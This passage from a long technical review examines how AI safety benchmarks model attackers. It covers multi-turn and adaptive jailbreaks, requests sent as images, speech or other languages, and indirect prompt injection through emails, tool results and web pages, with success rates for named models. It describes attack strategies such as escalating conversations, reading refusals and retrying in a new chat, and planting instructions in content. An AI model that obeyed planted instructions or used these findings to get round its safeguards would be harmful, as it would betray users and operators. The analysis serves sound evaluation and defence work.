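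To test for this, Iyer and colleagues propose measuring the extra text generated, the delay, the cost, the accuracy of the answers and how many requests the service can still handle. They also propose that the threat model state the attacker's budget, for example in requests per minute. Much of this is easy to measure, since operators typically pay by the amount of text a model processes. Operators can cap the length of each reply to limit the cost, but an attacker may still be able to stop the assistant from finishing its work.

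At least one test measures threats in this class. BenchOverflow, which Iyer and colleagues cite as evidence of the problem, measures how far ordinary text prompts can make models write too much. Iyer and colleagues' May 2026 audit found that none of the six established benchmarks does this, but newer tests may exist.

### Attackers with too much access

A threat model can also make the attacker too strong. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, many of them about who can access the training data, the model and its outputs. The researchers then compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers about the six most studied attacks, including corrupting the training data, copying a model by querying it, and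 working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

All six attacks turned out to be possible in practice, but Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often "too generous" to the attacker. Papers on corrupted training data tend to assume that the attacker can change a larger share than companies expose. If outsiders can alter only 1% of a firm's data, an attack that needs more than that will fail. Papers on copying a model, or on fooling it without seeing inside it, tend to assume that the attacker can make an unrealistic number of queries. In the survey, companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access.

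These findings don't carry over directly to chatbots. The survey also covers older kinds of machine learning, and Grosse and colleagues excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Anyone can query a public chatbot, often thousands of times. The participants were also unpaid volunteers describing their own systems. The study looked mainly at public access, so it may understate what an insider could do.

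Unrealistic access makes the estimated success rate too high, while leaving out a class of attackers makes it too low. An estimate with both errors could be wrong in either direction, and even if the errors cancelled out, the operator would still spend money on the wrong defence.

The same caution applies to the last column of the attack grid, where whether an empty cell matters depends on who has access to the product. Some attacks in this column are very effective. In one comparison that Iyer and colleagues cite, suppressing the words a model uses to refuse succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a standard jailbreak that the benchmarks do test. But several of the column's attacks require control over the model's internal calculations, which a stranger emailing a hosted assistant doesn't have. An operator who runs an open-weight model faces more risk if an attacker can access the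 server.

### A benchmark that lists its exclusions

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes two related benchmarks that state what they leave out. The older one, AILuminate, tests general-purpose chat systems with over 24,000 prompts in each supported language, covering twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Each test consists of one human message and one reply, which excludes harm that builds up over a conversation. Graders judge whether the reply is safe regardless of what the user intended, so AILuminate could catch a bad answer to a single message from a distressed user.

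AILuminate uses ordinary or openly harmful prompts. To test jailbreaks as well, MLCommons released the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* in October 2026. It sends 264 AILuminate prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, to eight open-weight models, both as written and rewritten with known jailbreaks. MLCommons implemented twelve jailbreaks but analysed only eleven, because the automated grader couldn't handle the twelfth.

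Jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Among the three smaller models, the increase was about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. MLCommons doesn't know whether those three resisted the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or answered in a form that the grader scored incorrectly. The effect was largest for violent crime, where the rate rose from 1.56% (three responses out of 192) to 16.67%.

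The absolute rates are uncertain. When MLCommons checked the automated grader against human labels, the grader missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses as unsafe. The overall rates in the main test were far lower, so the grader must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses there, presumably because more of them were plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The published results don't include the grader's error rates in the main test or show whether they were the same with and without jailbreaks.

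The list of exclusions is unusually thorough. The benchmark does not test:

- attacks that run over several turns or adapt to the system's replies
- images or any other input besides text
- agents and systems that use tools
- attempts to extract the operator's standing instructions
- poisoned data, other attacks on training, and changes to the model's weights
- attacks that need access to the model's internal state or exploit the surrounding infrastructure

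MLCommons also explains several of its choices, as Rescorla and Korver would want. It left out closed models partly because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. It dropped AILuminate's category for specialised advice because the standard there mostly requires a disclaimer, which someone using a jailbreak has already decided to ignore. The declaration is careful, but its list omits the language of the prompts.

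Leaving out multi-turn conversations matters even for an assistant that only drafts text, because the office manager can reply to a refusal and try again.

MLCommons gives each model one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. "Excellent" requires a rate of unsafe responses of at most 0.1%. The other grades compare the model with a fixed reference system. "Very Good" means no more than half the reference's rate, and "Good" means between half and one and a half times that rate. An operator who sees only "Jailbreak Resistance: Good" can't tell how the test handled conversation turns, tools or third parties, or how often the model fails.

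People who see only the grade don't see the limits declared in the full document. Those who consult the document still can't recalculate the grade for a different product, because MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard and by type of attack. It has decent reasons for this, including the risk of helping attackers and the grader's error rate. It is unclear how often buyers rely on the grade alone, though MLCommons itself discusses benchmarks as evidence for decisions to buy or release a model. A simple remedy would be to put the main limits in the grade's name, as in "resistance to single-message text jailbreaks".

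The test without jailbreaks also has too few prompts to show that a model deserves the top grade, Excellent. MLCommons applies the same thresholds to this test, which uses 264 prompts per model. By the calculation in the previous section, a model that gave no unsafe responses to those prompts could still have a true rate of unsafe responses of about 1.1%, eleven times the limit for Excellent.

### Which tests make which assumptions

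The table below lists seven common assumptions and tests that make or drop them. Besides the tests already described, it includes WASP, which plants instructions for agents that browse the web; BackdoorLLM, which tests models that somebody has tampered with; and CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese safety test. Three entries date from 2026: the MLCommons jailbreak test, the two-channel experiment by Sakib and colleagues, and aiXamine. The MLCommons test makes six of the seven assumptions and does not address the seventh, which concerns language.

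An operator could choose a set of tests so that, for nearly every assumption, at least one test drops it. The set would still miss attacks that break two assumptions at once, such as a planted instruction written in Chinese or hidden in an image, unless one test drops both.

| Assumption | Tests that make it | Tests that drop it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is the user | AILuminate, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, MLCommons Jailbreak | InjecAgent, AgentDojo, WASP, Sakib and colleagues |
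| One turn | AILuminate, AIR-Bench 2024, MLCommons Jailbreak | AgentDojo and WASP in part: the agent takes several steps, but the attacker doesn't converse with it |
| Text only | AILuminate, MLCommons Jailbreak | HarmBench in part: 110 of its 510 test behaviours involve images |
| English only | Unclear for MLCommons Jailbreak, which names no language | AILuminate, CHiSafetyBench, and StrongREJECT in part: one of its jailbreaks translates the request |
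| Fixed attacks | AILuminate, InjecAgent, MLCommons Jailbreak | HarmBench and aiXamine in part: some of their attacks change in response to the model's replies |
| Unaltered model | AILuminate, HarmBench, InjecAgent, AgentDojo, MLCommons Jailbreak | BackdoorLLM |
| Harm comes from content, not actions | AILuminate, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, MLCommons Jailbreak | InjecAgent, AgentDojo, WASP, AgentHarm, Sakib and colleagues |

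## Experiments that change how a malicious user attacks

If the email assistant refuses to write a phishing email, the office manager can argue with it, open a new chat and reword the request, attach the request as a picture, or ask in Portuguese. A typical benchmark item allows none of these, and the MLCommons jailbreak test explicitly excludes the first three. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 allow one of them and measure how much more often the attack succeeds. Ideally, such an experiment would keep the models, requests, grader and number of attempts the same. Few do, and sometimes the unintended changes affect the result more than the intended one.

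### Conversations instead of single messages

Researchers have known for some time that people can jailbreak a model through conversation. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MHJ, a 2024 collection of human jailbreaks with 537 conversations of 2 to 34 turns.

In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used DiagSafe, a benchmark released in October 2026, to test 11 open-weight models on 3,489 prompts in English and Chinese. About 30% of the prompts are scripted conversations, generally with three to five user messages. In these conversations, the share of unsafe replies rose steadily from turn to turn, which Li and colleagues attribute to the earlier exchanges making the model less likely to refuse.

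A simpler explanation is that the scripts escalate by design, so the last message usually asks for something worse than the first. A model that ignored the earlier exchanges might show the same rise. Sending the last message on its own would help separate the two explanations. Comparing the overall rates for the conversations and the single messages wouldn't settle the question, because they contain different requests.

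*AutoAdv* compares the two directly. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attacker that succeeded 35% of the time with a single message and 86% of the time over five turns. But five turns also give the attacker five chances. If each message were an independent attempt with a 35% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.65^5 \approx 88\%$$

Extra attempts alone could account for nearly all of the difference, but probably not the whole of it, because attempts at the same request aren't independent. A model that firmly refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, so five separate messages would succeed less than 88% of the time.

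Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much multi-turn attacks depend on the number of attempts, though they didn't test single messages. They ran five published attack methods on the same 159 harmful requests, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 messages, then with at most 10 messages and no restarts. They also tried replacing each method's own grader with three AI graders that had to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table shows the success rates against GPT-4o.

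| Method | Writes each message after seeing the replies | Up to 50 messages | Up to 10 messages | Up to 10 messages, three graders agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| XTeaming | Yes | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| CoA | No | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | No | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| FITD | No | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |

Reducing the number of messages halved ActorBreaker's success rate but hardly affected Crescendo's. The grader mattered even more for FITD. With the full message budget, requiring all three graders to agree cut its success rate from 86.8% to 17.6% on the same conversations. An operator who compared a multi-turn rate from one paper with a single-turn rate from another could think the multi-turn attack was more dangerous when the grader was just more lenient.

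In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found that about half of an attacker's messages from a successful conversation were enough, on average, to get the same result in a new one, though the attacker may have needed the other messages to find the ones that worked.

The choice of attacks matters as well. Song and colleagues' multi-turn prompts had a higher success rate than the strongest existing set, by 54 points on a small DeepSeek model and 34.6 points on GPT-4.1-mini. Both sets are multi-turn, so the number of turns can't explain the gap. Some of it may come from how they built the benchmark, because they kept prompts that had already succeeded against a group of models, and the two AI graders that helped choose the prompts also scored the final results. They report that some kinds of request that look safe in single messages succeed much more often in conversation,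 but they changed the attack method along with the number of turns.

Even a single message can be much more effective than a standard test suggests. For part of DiagSafe, Li and colleagues rewrote plain requests as elaborate writing or analysis tasks with the harmful aim embedded in them. The models' unsafe rates on these tasks were 1.9 to 8.4 times their rates on the rest of the benchmark. The rest includes conversations and jailbreaks as well as plain requests, which probably makes the increase look smaller than it would against plain requests alone. Conventional jailbreak templates had much less consistent effects, and one model, MiniMax-M3, gave fewer unsafe answers with them than without.

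### Attackers who learn from refusals

A real attacker can read a refusal and try something else, but a fixed set of attacks stays the same whatever the model replies. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests adaptive attacks using an attacking model and a defending model. Each of its 21 scenarios gives the defender a job and a rule it must not break. In one, the defender drafts replies to support tickets and must never include a certain referral code.

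In each contest, the attacker submitted text, received the defender's answer and the score, and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The attacker had access to earlier rounds, but the defender didn't, as if a user had opened a new chat each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each pairing played five contests per scenario, for a total of 945. Automatic checks written for each scenario decided whether the attack had succeeded, so the grader stayed the same throughout.

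| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one message would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models. However, the contrast overstates the effect of learning, because the attacker also gets 14 more attempts. Jain and colleagues also revised the scenarios during development, partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The difference might be smaller in scenarios chosen without this aim.

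A second experiment, on three of the scenarios, gave attackers up to 15 attempts per contest whether or not they could see their earlier attempts and the replies. An attacker who could see them succeeded in 13 of 36 contests (36%), while one who couldn't see them succeeded in none of 36. By the calculation given earlier for tests with no successes, zero out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, still far below 36%.

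This is good evidence that extra attempts don't explain everything, at least in those three scenarios. It doesn't contradict the calculation for *AutoAdv*, where single messages already worked about a third of the time, so repeating them would help. Repetition alone helps much less against a target that almost always resists the first message, and the attacker has to learn something from each failure.

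Jain and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded less often when the defender remembered earlier rounds (31.5% of contests) than when it started afresh each round (57.4%). This seems to contradict the DiagSafe result. The results probably differ because a string of failed attacks makes the attacker's purpose obvious, while a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates slowly does not. An evaluator who tests only long conversations could therefore miss the easier attack, in which the office manager deletes the chat after every refusal.

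*Adaptive Adversaries* covers more than malicious users. Eleven of its 21 scenarios involve instructions planted in content, where the attacker would often be a third party, who can also try repeatedly. The experiment with equal attempts covers only three scenarios, so its 36% success rate may not be typical.

Another weakness of fixed attack sets is that the attacks may suit only the model they were developed against. Jain and colleagues saved the attacker's texts from 62 successful contests and sent them to all three defenders. They worked 67.2% of the time against the original defender but only 11.8% against the other two. Transfer also depended on direction. Texts that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while texts that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

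A new model can therefore do well on old jailbreaks simply because they were written for other models. The large gap between Gemini 3's *aiXamine* scores on fixed and adaptive jailbreaks, described earlier, fits this explanation. Fixed sets are therefore a poor guide to what a persistent user could do.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often. When all five methods had the same budget and graders, Crescendo and XTeaming, the two that write each message after seeing the replies, had the highest success rates against all four models. Against GPT-5, Crescendo succeeded 18.3% of the time and XTeaming 25.2%, while none of the other methods exceeded 11.3%. The five methods differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with equal attempts.

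### Pictures and speech instead of typed text

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) come closest to changing only the form of the request. They gave three open models the same harmful requests as text or as a picture of that text. The pictures raised the attack success rate by an average of 11.6 points across 13 kinds of harm. They also compared these pictures with attacks that already put part of the request in an image. Across all comparisons, the average increase was about 7 points, and the rate went up in 126 of 156 cases.

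Adding a picture doesn't always help the attacker. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight models and found an overall attack success rate of 35% with text alone and 31% with text and images. Adding images lowered the rate from 30% to 9% for GPT-4o but raised it from 31% to 47% for Qwen VL Plus. The overall result may differ from Lee and colleagues' because of where the harmful words appear. One of the formats in *Alignment Drift* leaves them in the text and adds an innocuous picture, so the model can still recognise the request as easily as before.

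*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) also reports that attacks succeeded more often when the harm was in the text (47%) than in the image (32%), but the two sets contain different requests. A model may also fail to understand a harmful picture and give a useless answer that counts as safe. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) warns that this makes safety comparisons unfair. It also describes the opposite problem, where a model refused a request in plain text but answered it in detail when the same request combined text, an image and synthetic speech.

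Speech seems to weaken some models' safeguards too. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers reading harmful requests aloud and tested eight models with speech, with text alone, and with text accompanied by silence or background noise. Speech produced the highest rates of harmful or borderline answers overall. Adding silence or noise to a written request also raised the rate by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral, an open model. The wording stayed the same, so a more persuasive request can't explain this increase.

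The speech comparison is less exact, because the volunteers spoke the harmful part and typed a short follow-up question. Savoldi and colleagues also separated real refusals from answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of clearly unsafe answers (1.1%), but 9.9% of its answers were safe by accident. A later version that understood speech better might be less safe even with the same safeguards.

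Other audio experiments change the attack along with the input. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), one jailbreak's success rate on a standard set of requests rose from 44% as text to 58% as audio on GPT-4o Realtime, but fell from 99% to 85% on Qwen2.5-Omni. The style of delivery also changed. *Beyond Text* (2025) reports that attacks using altered images or audio succeeded more than 75% of the time on models that had resisted every text-only attack. A perfect text score can therefore be badly misleading, but the alterations also make the attack stronger, so the input type alone doesn't explain the increase.

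### English and other languages

Government institutes have also compared how models respond in different languages, through the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ten languages and two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, and people judged whether the replies were acceptable.

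Models were usually slightly less safe in other languages than in English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. But on privacy, the acceptability rate in English was lower than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 points for the other.

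Human judges are a major strength here, because AI graders also vary in accuracy by language. The network's AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Often it had accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. A study that relied on this grader could easily miss a real gap between languages or find one that didn't exist. The main remaining problems are translation quality, the small number of judges and the reliance on a single run. The models are also old, since the exercise dates from February 2025, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

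Newer tests mostly find gaps in the same direction, but of different sizes:

- *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores replies from 0 to 1, where 1 is a refusal. It compares English with an average over English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Leaving out two models whose providers blocked every prompt, the average score was about 0.03 lower across all four languages. English makes up a quarter of that average, so the gap between English and the other three is about 0.04. Three of the remaining twelve models scored slightly higher on the mixture than on English alone.
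- *RedVox* found unsafe answers to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of those in French, German, Italian and Spanish. The English set was larger, so the requests weren't exactly the same.
- In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 translated ones (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Machine translation may have changed some prompts, and a small AI model did the grading.
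- DiagSafe found slightly higher unsafe rates in Chinese than in English for most of its 11 models.

These studies mostly measure what happens when someone makes a harmful request in their own language. An attacker who speaks several languages can choose whichever one works best, so the average gap understates their advantage. A model's weaker skills in a language can also hide the problem. *A Translational Note* points out that a model that can't write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba will seem to respect copyright better in Yoruba than in English.

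### Which assumption matters most

Letting the attacker learn from refusals has the largest effect among the experiments that isolate an assumption reasonably well. With the same number of attempts, it raised the success rate from 0% to 36%. Turning a request into a picture raised it by 11.6 points, and most of the language comparisons found differences of roughly 4 to 15 points. Multi-turn conversation could also have a large effect, but the published comparisons don't separate it well enough from extra attempts and stronger attacks to rank it.

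Even this ranking is tentative, because the studies use different models and requests, and *Adaptive Adversaries* uses scenarios designed to reward persistence. The choice of grader and attacks can also affect results more than any of these assumptions, as the changes of 69 and 54 points show. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organised, success rates differed by 23 points between attack programs, although all used the same underlying model.

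The increase from 5.1% to 10.0% in *RedVox* is only a few percentage points, but it would roughly double the expected harm per request. An operator with many Spanish-speaking users should therefore test in Spanish. But if the operator can make only one addition to a test of single English messages, the best choice is probably an attacker who reads each refusal and tries again in a new chat.

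## Experiments in which a third party attacks through content

In the experiments on malicious users, the office manager was the attacker. Here the attacker is a stranger who wants the firm's invoices and can't argue with the email assistant or open a new chat, but can send it a message. Greshake and colleagues were the first to describe this kind of attack, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They named it indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real products such as Microsoft's Bing Chat.

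These were demonstrations, and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that Greshake and colleagues did most of the work by hand on their own testbeds. The injected text worked partly because it imitated the markers that delimit a system instruction. The demonstrations could show an operator that an email assistant was vulnerable, but not how often an attack would succeed, which the risk formula requires.

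### How the attack became a test

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 30 agents followed an attacker's instructions. Each test case pairs an ordinary user request with a tool result containing an attacker's instruction, either to do something harmful or to send out private data. GPT-4, prompted to alternate between written reasoning and tool calls, followed the attacker's instruction 24% of the time. Reinforcing the instruction with a stock "hacking prompt" nearly doubled that rate.

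InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, covering 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools. Since 17 times 62 is 1,054, the cases evidently include every possible pairing. The set therefore repeats 62 attacks in 17 settings, which gives it much less variety than 1,054 different attacks would have. A model that had learned to ignore the stock hacking prompt might resist most of them.

AgentDojo, released a few months later, is closer to a working office. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes its four simulated settings: a workspace with email, calendar and files, a bank, a travel booking system and a team chat. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text would, such as in the body of an email. After each run, a program checks whether, for example, an email was sent or money was transferred, so the score doesn't depend on an AI grader. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti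 et al., 2024) started with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and now offers over 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's.

AgentDojo also measures whether the agent finishes the user's task, which matters because an assistant that refused to open any email would have a perfect security score. It also gives the agent each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary request from the user. If the agent can't forward a calendar when its own user asks, its failure to do so for a stranger is weak evidence of good defences. AgentHarm, as described earlier, has no such check, so an agent can score well because it is incompetent. WASP, the benchmark for agents that browse the web, deals with the same problem by scoring partial progress towards the attacker's goal separately from success, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026).

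InjecAgent and AgentDojo put little emphasis on third-party instructions that the agent should follow. Such instructions are common in real email. For example, a colleague writes "please send the signed copy to legal", and the office manager wants it done. A defence that strips every command out of incoming text could do well on these two benchmarks and still ruin the product by removing requests that the user wants carried out. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions.

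The older tests no longer separate the best models. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, that its models score at or near the maximum on most public benchmarks for prompt injection. It has retired an earlier red-teaming benchmark for the same reason.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic replaced that benchmark with one from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The new benchmark grew out of the public competition mentioned earlier, in which more capable models were only slightly less vulnerable. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model was vulnerable to some of them. Participants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. This goal is harder than AgentDojo's and probably more realistic, since a fraudster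 who wants invoices every month has to keep the office manager from noticing the first theft.

The paper on the competition, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. So the companies helped write up a test of their own models. This is less worrying than if a single company had done it, because rivals have little reason to let each other bias the results.

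The benchmark uses 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and other work with tools. In each, a successful attack causes harm that the user can't undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files, compromising the system or moving money. Gray Swan and its partners collected attacks from participants, removed duplicates and kept 1,130 that worked well across several models. Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1% and 20.0%.

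Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own model came first. It tested Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the setup should favour the competitors. It also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results aren't comparable, because participants developed attacks directly against that model. But Anthropic helped to build the benchmark in early 2026 and released its model in July, so it had time to train against similar attacks, deliberately or not. Anthropic says that the environments in its separate browser test did not appear in training, but it doesn't say this about the Gray Swan attacks.

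The set of attacks is also fixed. Keeping only attacks that work on several models avoids the problem found in *Adaptive Adversaries*, where texts that had beaten one model mostly failed on others. But such attacks may well share a trick, and removing duplicates doesn't remove paraphrases. If most of the 1,130 attacks are variations on a few ideas, a model that recognises those ideas will resist nearly all the attacks but could still fail against one based on a new idea. The number of distinct ideas would be more informative than the number of attacks.

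These results are from July, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models may not be more resistant. Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model at the time, had a slightly higher attack success rate than Opus 5 within 15 attempts (2.6%).

### Repeated attempts

A fraudster whose first email fails can send more. The calculation used earlier for five-turn jailbreaks has a general form: if each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

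$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with $p$ = 3.1% and $k$ = 15, this gives about 38%. The reported figure is 20.0%, so the attempts are far from independent, most likely because successes are concentrated in some scenarios.

Hypothetically, suppose each attack attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22. The average success rate for one attempt would be the published 3.1%. With 15 attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once about 90% of the time in each of the six weak scenarios and still never in the rest, for an average of 19.4%, which also matches the published figure. Other patterns would fit both numbers, but all would require either some scenarios to be much weaker than others or the attacker's attempts to tend to fail together.

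The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave in to 4.7% of single attempts on an earlier Gray Swan test. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the gap between prediction and result widens with more attempts.

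Anthropic's own tests show the concentration directly because they count both successful attempts and scenarios with at least one success. In its computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios against Claude Opus 5. The overall success rate was 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them came from one scenario, which implies a rate of about 7.5% there. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the same overall rate would have produced at least one success in roughly nine of the 14.

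The 0.54% figure is therefore a poor description of an operator's risk. A product faces a much higher rate if it resembles the weak scenario, and may face almost none if it resembles the other 13. Anthropic reports how many scenarios had a successful attack but not what happened in them, so the operator can't tell which scenarios the email assistant resembles.

Counting scenarios can also change whether a safeguard appears to help. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in coding with and without probes, which inspect the results that tools return and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. With probes, the share of attempts that succeeded fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. This may be noise, but it shows why an operator would want both numbers.

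Third parties can also multiply their attempts by putting an instruction on a public web page. Anthropic notes that one such instruction can reach every agent that reads the page, without the attacker choosing any targets. The number of attempts in the risk formula is then the number of readings. If 10,000 assistants read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, 20 will obey on average. The actual number could easily be zero or several thousand, because assistants built on the same model tend to react alike to the same words.

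### Users and third parties on the same model

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the results OpenAI published for both classes of attacker on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the direct attacks, GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, wrote malicious instructions that arrived in the chat as if a user had typed them. About 0.05% of these attacks succeeded. In the indirect attacks, the instructions came in through tools and outside content, and 3.77% succeeded on average.

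Third-party attacks through content succeed about 75 times as often as attacks by users. If each successful attack did the same harm, third parties would cause more harm than users if they made more than about one attack for every 75 by users.

But the two sets of attacks differ, and differences in their strength may explain some of the gap. An attacker that OpenAI has trained its models to resist will score low through either channel. Running the same attacker with the same budget through both channels would help show how much the channel matters. Sending identical text through both would not be enough, because an order to forward invoices is an attack only when it doesn't come from the user.

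The newer model GPT-6 Sol shows the same pattern. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures of 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, so 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If the tests stayed the same, the success rate of direct attacks fell by about 80% between the two models, while that of indirect attacks fell by only about 25%.

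Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 show the opposite pattern. When a malicious user asked for a harmful task on a computer, such as compiling information on a private person, the model failed to refuse 6.25% of the time. Planted instructions in computer use succeeded in about 0.5% of attempts. These tests are even less alike than OpenAI's. The malicious users made 112 different requests, some of them perhaps borderline, while an attacker had optimised the planted instructions. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that third-party attacks always succeed more often.

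Two tests of the same attacker class can also disagree. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the two other versions of GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Sol, with rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the order is reversed: an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%. OpenAI's three rates are so close that their order may be due to chance. But a buyer who saw only those rates would think the three models about equally vulnerable, while on Gray Swan's benchmark Luna is more than twice as vulnerable as Sol.

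### Code, screens and browsers

An agent's surface is the setting in which it works and can be attacked, and results for one surface may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts in a coding environment produced no successes, even without safeguards. In a graphical environment, where the model works by looking at a screen and clicking, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

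Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the February test also had 14, then all 200 attempts failed in three of them, even without safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded in each.

The success rate for attacks in coding was zero in February, but in the July results 7.03% of attempts succeeded against a later model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 could have been more vulnerable than its predecessor, but it seems more likely that the attacks had improved, since the attacking tool, Gray Swan's Shade, is designed to get better at exploiting models over time. The February score may therefore have been mainly a result of weaker attacks.

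The July results cover four Anthropic models on several surfaces. In the table, the first column of rates gives the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The other rate columns give the share of all attempts that succeeded. All four models used extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
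|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four models on the Gray Swan benchmark but best in the browser. An operator who used the Gray Swan result to choose between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 for a browsing assistant would have picked Mythos 5, against which planted instructions succeeded about 30 times as often as against Sonnet 5. The ranking reverses as it did in the invented example with models A and B, except that here the attacker is a third party in both tests. Including third-party attackers in an evaluation therefore isn't enough if they attack through a different surface from the one the model will face in use.

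The columns differ in attacker as well as surface. In coding, Anthropic tested the newer models with attacks that Shade had developed against earlier ones. In computer use, Shade developed its attacks directly on the test cases. In the browser, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks. The high browser rates could therefore reflect more skilful attackers as well as a weaker surface. But the attackers can't fully explain the reversal, because Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 faced the same browser test.

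Extended thinking also had opposite effects on different surfaces, lowering Opus 4.8's rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raising it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. An operator who turned it on because of the coding results would have made a browsing product less secure.

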